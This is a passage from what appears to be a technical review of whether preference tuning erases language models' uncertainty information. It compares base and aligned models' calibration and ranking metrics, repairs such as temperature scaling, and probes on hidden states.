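| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 6% → 25% | 97% → 89% | 52% → 31% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 8% → 24% | 97% → 89% | 54% → 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 13% → 40% | 96% → 77% | 44% → 22% |

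The aligned models' very confident answers are much less reliable than the base models', but still far more reliable than the aligned models' less confident answers. The gap between very confident and less confident answers is 42 to 56 points for the base models and 45 to 58 points for the aligned ones, and none of the five resembles Model B.

The same paper followed Llama-3.1-8B through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The number of wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or higher rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of all answers at that confidence rose from about 7% to 28%, while their accuracy fell only from 96% to 87%. A model that raised all its probabilities but still ranked its answers in the same order would show much the same pattern.

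A second sequence, starting from Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret because the DPO model's answers were about 30 or 40 tokens long, compared with three for the base model. The average token probability therefore reflected the wording as well as the answer.

Liu measured the entropy of the token probabilities at each stage of one training sequence. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, so about two thirds remained. This entropy is useful only if it is higher where the model is wrong. On GSM8K, the token entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.724, and keeping only the least uncertain half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.52. Entropy therefore helped identify errors in school maths but was almost no help with misconceptions, where a base model's confidence may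 not have been much use either.

### When accuracy changes as well

Measures of ranking also depend on how often the model is right. Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that if nearly all of a model's answers are good, the area under its accuracy curve will be high regardless of how it assigns confidence. Tian and colleagues' AUC is such a measure.

In the example above, the base model's AUC is 0.85 and Model B's is 0.75. Suppose a third tuned model is ten points less accurate than the base model on each half, at 80% and 50%, but still assigns higher confidence to the more accurate half. Its AUC is also 0.75. AUC can therefore mislead, giving the same score to a model that only lost accuracy and one whose confidence no longer separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones. AUROC distinguishes the two much better, though the third model's AUROC is still slightly below the base model's,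 at 0.66 compared with 0.70.

So without the accuracies of the two Llama-2-70B models, we can't conclude from the lower AUC after RLHF that the ranking got worse. For Mistral-7B, *The Alignment Paradox* reports conflicting accuracies. In its main results, accuracy falls from 52% to 42% with alignment. In a second breakdown of the same questions, apparently with different prompts, it rises from about 36% to 48%. If the prompt can change the base model's accuracy by about 16 points, it could easily change how well the model's confidence ranks its answers too, so the table above deserves some caution.

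### When every probability is close to 1

Sharpening can make a model seem to have lost its ranking when the ranking is still there in the later decimal places. If tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 10 and rescales them, then in a choice between two options, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.983, and 0.9 becomes a number that differs from 1 only in the tenth decimal place. A temperature of 10 would undo this, and the best temperature for one model in Hu's moderation test was 9.0.

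With the exact probabilities, the AUROC is still 0.70. With confidence estimated from only ten sampled answers per question, it falls to about 0.53, even though tuning has removed no information. All ten samples agree on every question in the first half and on 84% of those in the second, so most questions in both halves get the same confidence.

Token probabilities in real aligned models hold information about correctness that samples miss. Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 right and 500 wrong answers each from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The exact average probability reached 0.661 and 0.723, and the entropy of the final token distribution reached 0.686 and 0.732. Samples at temperature 0.7 repeated the same wrong answer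 in about 70% of cases.

The same paper reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned ones, which would be a nearly total loss if the two figures covered comparable answers. But the comparison appears in a discussion of answers that were wrong at a confidence of at least 0.95, and 0.51 is very close to the figure for sample agreement within the confident group. If the base model's figure covers all its answers and the aligned model's covers only the confident ones, much of the difference comes from the selection, because answers that all have high confidence leave little variation to rank.

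Saturation also limits what outsiders can do with a closed model. If the provider rounds the probabilities it returns to a few digits, the ranking may exist but be impossible to recover from them.

### What a successful repair can prove

The repairs use different amounts of outside help, so their success supports different conclusions.

| Repair | What it draws on | What success can show at most |
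|---|---|---|
| One fitted temperature | The aligned model's probabilities and a few labelled questions | The ranking was already in the probabilities |
| Repeated sampling | The aligned model's answers | The ranking is visible in how often each answer appears |
| Asking for stated confidence | Text from the aligned model | The model can express the ranking without more training |
| Temperature predicted from hidden states | Internal activations and training data | A small network can compute the ranking from the activations |
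| Readout trained on graded answers | Internal activations and many labels | The same, though the labels may have taught most of it |
| Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | Labels and new weights | The model can learn the ranking, perhaps for the first time |
| Rewarding calibrated stated confidence | Graded answers and new weights | The same |
| Merging with the base model | The base model's weights | Nothing about the aligned model alone |

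A single temperature is the cleanest test because it has one adjustable number and, with two options, doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. It therefore can't add missing information. A low ECE isn't enough to pass the test, since the same rescaling brought Model B's ECE to zero. The rescaled confidence must also predict better than a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy.

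*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that confidence scores can still be little help in telling correct answers from wrong ones after a large fall in ECE. GPT-4.1 made 554 placements in a collaborative task with images, and 296 were correct. Its average confidence was 97%. Scaling with a temperature of 16.5 lowered that to 53%, close to the actual accuracy, and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC was 0.644 before scaling and 0.623 after.

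After scaling, the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.271, worse than the 0.249 from always forecasting 53%. GPT-4.1's stated belief scored 0.253, which is also no better than the constant forecast. Its probabilities did rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, so they contained some information about which answers were right. The comparison included no base model, so it isn't clear whether tuning removed the rest of that information or the model never had it for this task.

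Adaptive temperature scaling can use more information, because hidden states encode the question as well as anything the model has computed about its answer. If the model usually gets questions about minor sports teams wrong, a trained layer can learn to lower confidence on them, whether or not the aligned model represented its own uncertainty.

### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers often test for hidden knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. *The Alignment Paradox* trained probes on 4,000 answers from versions of Mistral-7B, half of them right and all given with a confidence of at least 0.95. It compared a model before and after ten passes of DPO.

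| Layer (of 32) | Starting model, AUROC | After ten passes of DPO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| 24 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| 31 | 0.809 | 0.804 |

The differences in probe performance are about as large as the variation between test splits, so the extra DPO barely affected whatever the probes were using. The model's outputs, however, got much worse. Between the first pass and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy on the factual questions fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

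The paper labels the starting model "Base", but the pretrained Mistral-7B gave only 97 wrong answers at that confidence, far too few for this test. The starting model had probably already been through instruction training. The experiment therefore shows that heavy further DPO doesn't erase the signal, but it doesn't show what the first round of tuning did.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with nearly the same properties, in the base, supervised and fully tuned models. Researchers believe this small set of neurons adjusts how sharp the output distribution is while hardly affecting which token ranks first. Tuning evidently doesn't rebuild this part of the network, but the neurons could still receive different inputs afterward, so the finding is only mildly encouraging.

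It is harder to tell what a successful probe has learned. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for answers a model generates itself, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the hidden states. It also found that automatic rules for marking answers right or wrong could create a false probe signal, which persisted in the usual check of transferring the probe to other data.

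The same paper built a task without these shortcuts. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores 0.500. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore hold more information than the output reveals, though the difference in this test was modest.

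Even a genuine probe signal may have little to do with the particular model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, such as the subject of the question, and a private part, such as whether the model recalled the fact. It trains one probe on the hidden states of the model that answered and another on those of a different model reading the same question, and counts only the first probe's advantage over the second as private knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that models can judge other models' answers about as well as their own, which suggests that the public part may be large.

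### The case for survival

The best evidence that uncertainty information survives comes from the aligned model's own probabilities, because nobody trained them on labels of right and wrong answers. They separate reliable from unreliable answers in all five of the 2026 pairs, and they still carry a signal among answers with probabilities above 0.95. Kadavath and colleagues repaired their RLHF policy's calibration with a single temperature. These results fit well with the idealized reward formula, under which tuning exaggerates the differences between probabilities but keeps their order.

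The most serious objection is that this ranking may reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Almost any model would be less confident about the birthplace of a minor politician than about the capital of France. An aligned model could keep this information about general difficulty but lose information about which obscure facts it can recall. An overall AUROC does not distinguish between these two kinds of information.

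A ranking by general difficulty is still useful for deciding which answers to check, but it does not show that the base model's uncertainty survived. This objection applies to both raw probabilities and trained readouts, but more strongly to trained readouts because they can learn difficulty from their labels.

### The case for partial loss

Preference tuning could plausibly lose some of the order. In the reward formula, the difference between two answers' rewards, divided by the penalty strength *b*, is added to the log odds between them. Base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have log odds of 2.2 and 0.4, a gap of 1.8. With *b* = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.18 unrelated to correctness is enough to close that gap. Reward models do respond to length, tone and confident wording. These differences vary from question to question, so they would scramble the order, and no later remapping could restore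 it.

Some of the measurements fit this. After tuning, the most confident 17% of Mistral-7B's answers were right 79% of the time, whereas the most confident 11% of the base model's were right 96% of the time. The difference in group size probably doesn't explain the 17-point gap. Tian and colleagues' lower AUC for Llama-2-70B also fits. So does He and colleagues' word-matching experiment, since confidence carried over from another task need not follow the original confidence ranking.

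However, almost every reported drop in ranking has another possible cause. The aligned model may be less accurate, confidence scores based on ten samples may tie, a fixed threshold may cut the two models' answers at different points, or the researchers may have selected only the confident answers. Mistral-7B's overall accuracy fell by about ten points in the same test, which could explain much of the 17-point drop. The case for partial loss therefore rests more on the mechanism than on a clean measurement. Real rewards are noisy, so some loss is likely, but its size is unknown and probably differs between training recipes.

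Even a moderate loss of uncertainty information would force a model to withhold many more correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. It simulates a model that is wrong on 25% of its answers and must withhold enough of them to bring its error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model also has to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and at 0.71 it has to withhold 52%. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. After perfect recalibration, models at 0.85 and 0.71 would have the same low ECE, but the model at 0.71 would still have to withhold nearly twice as many correct answers.
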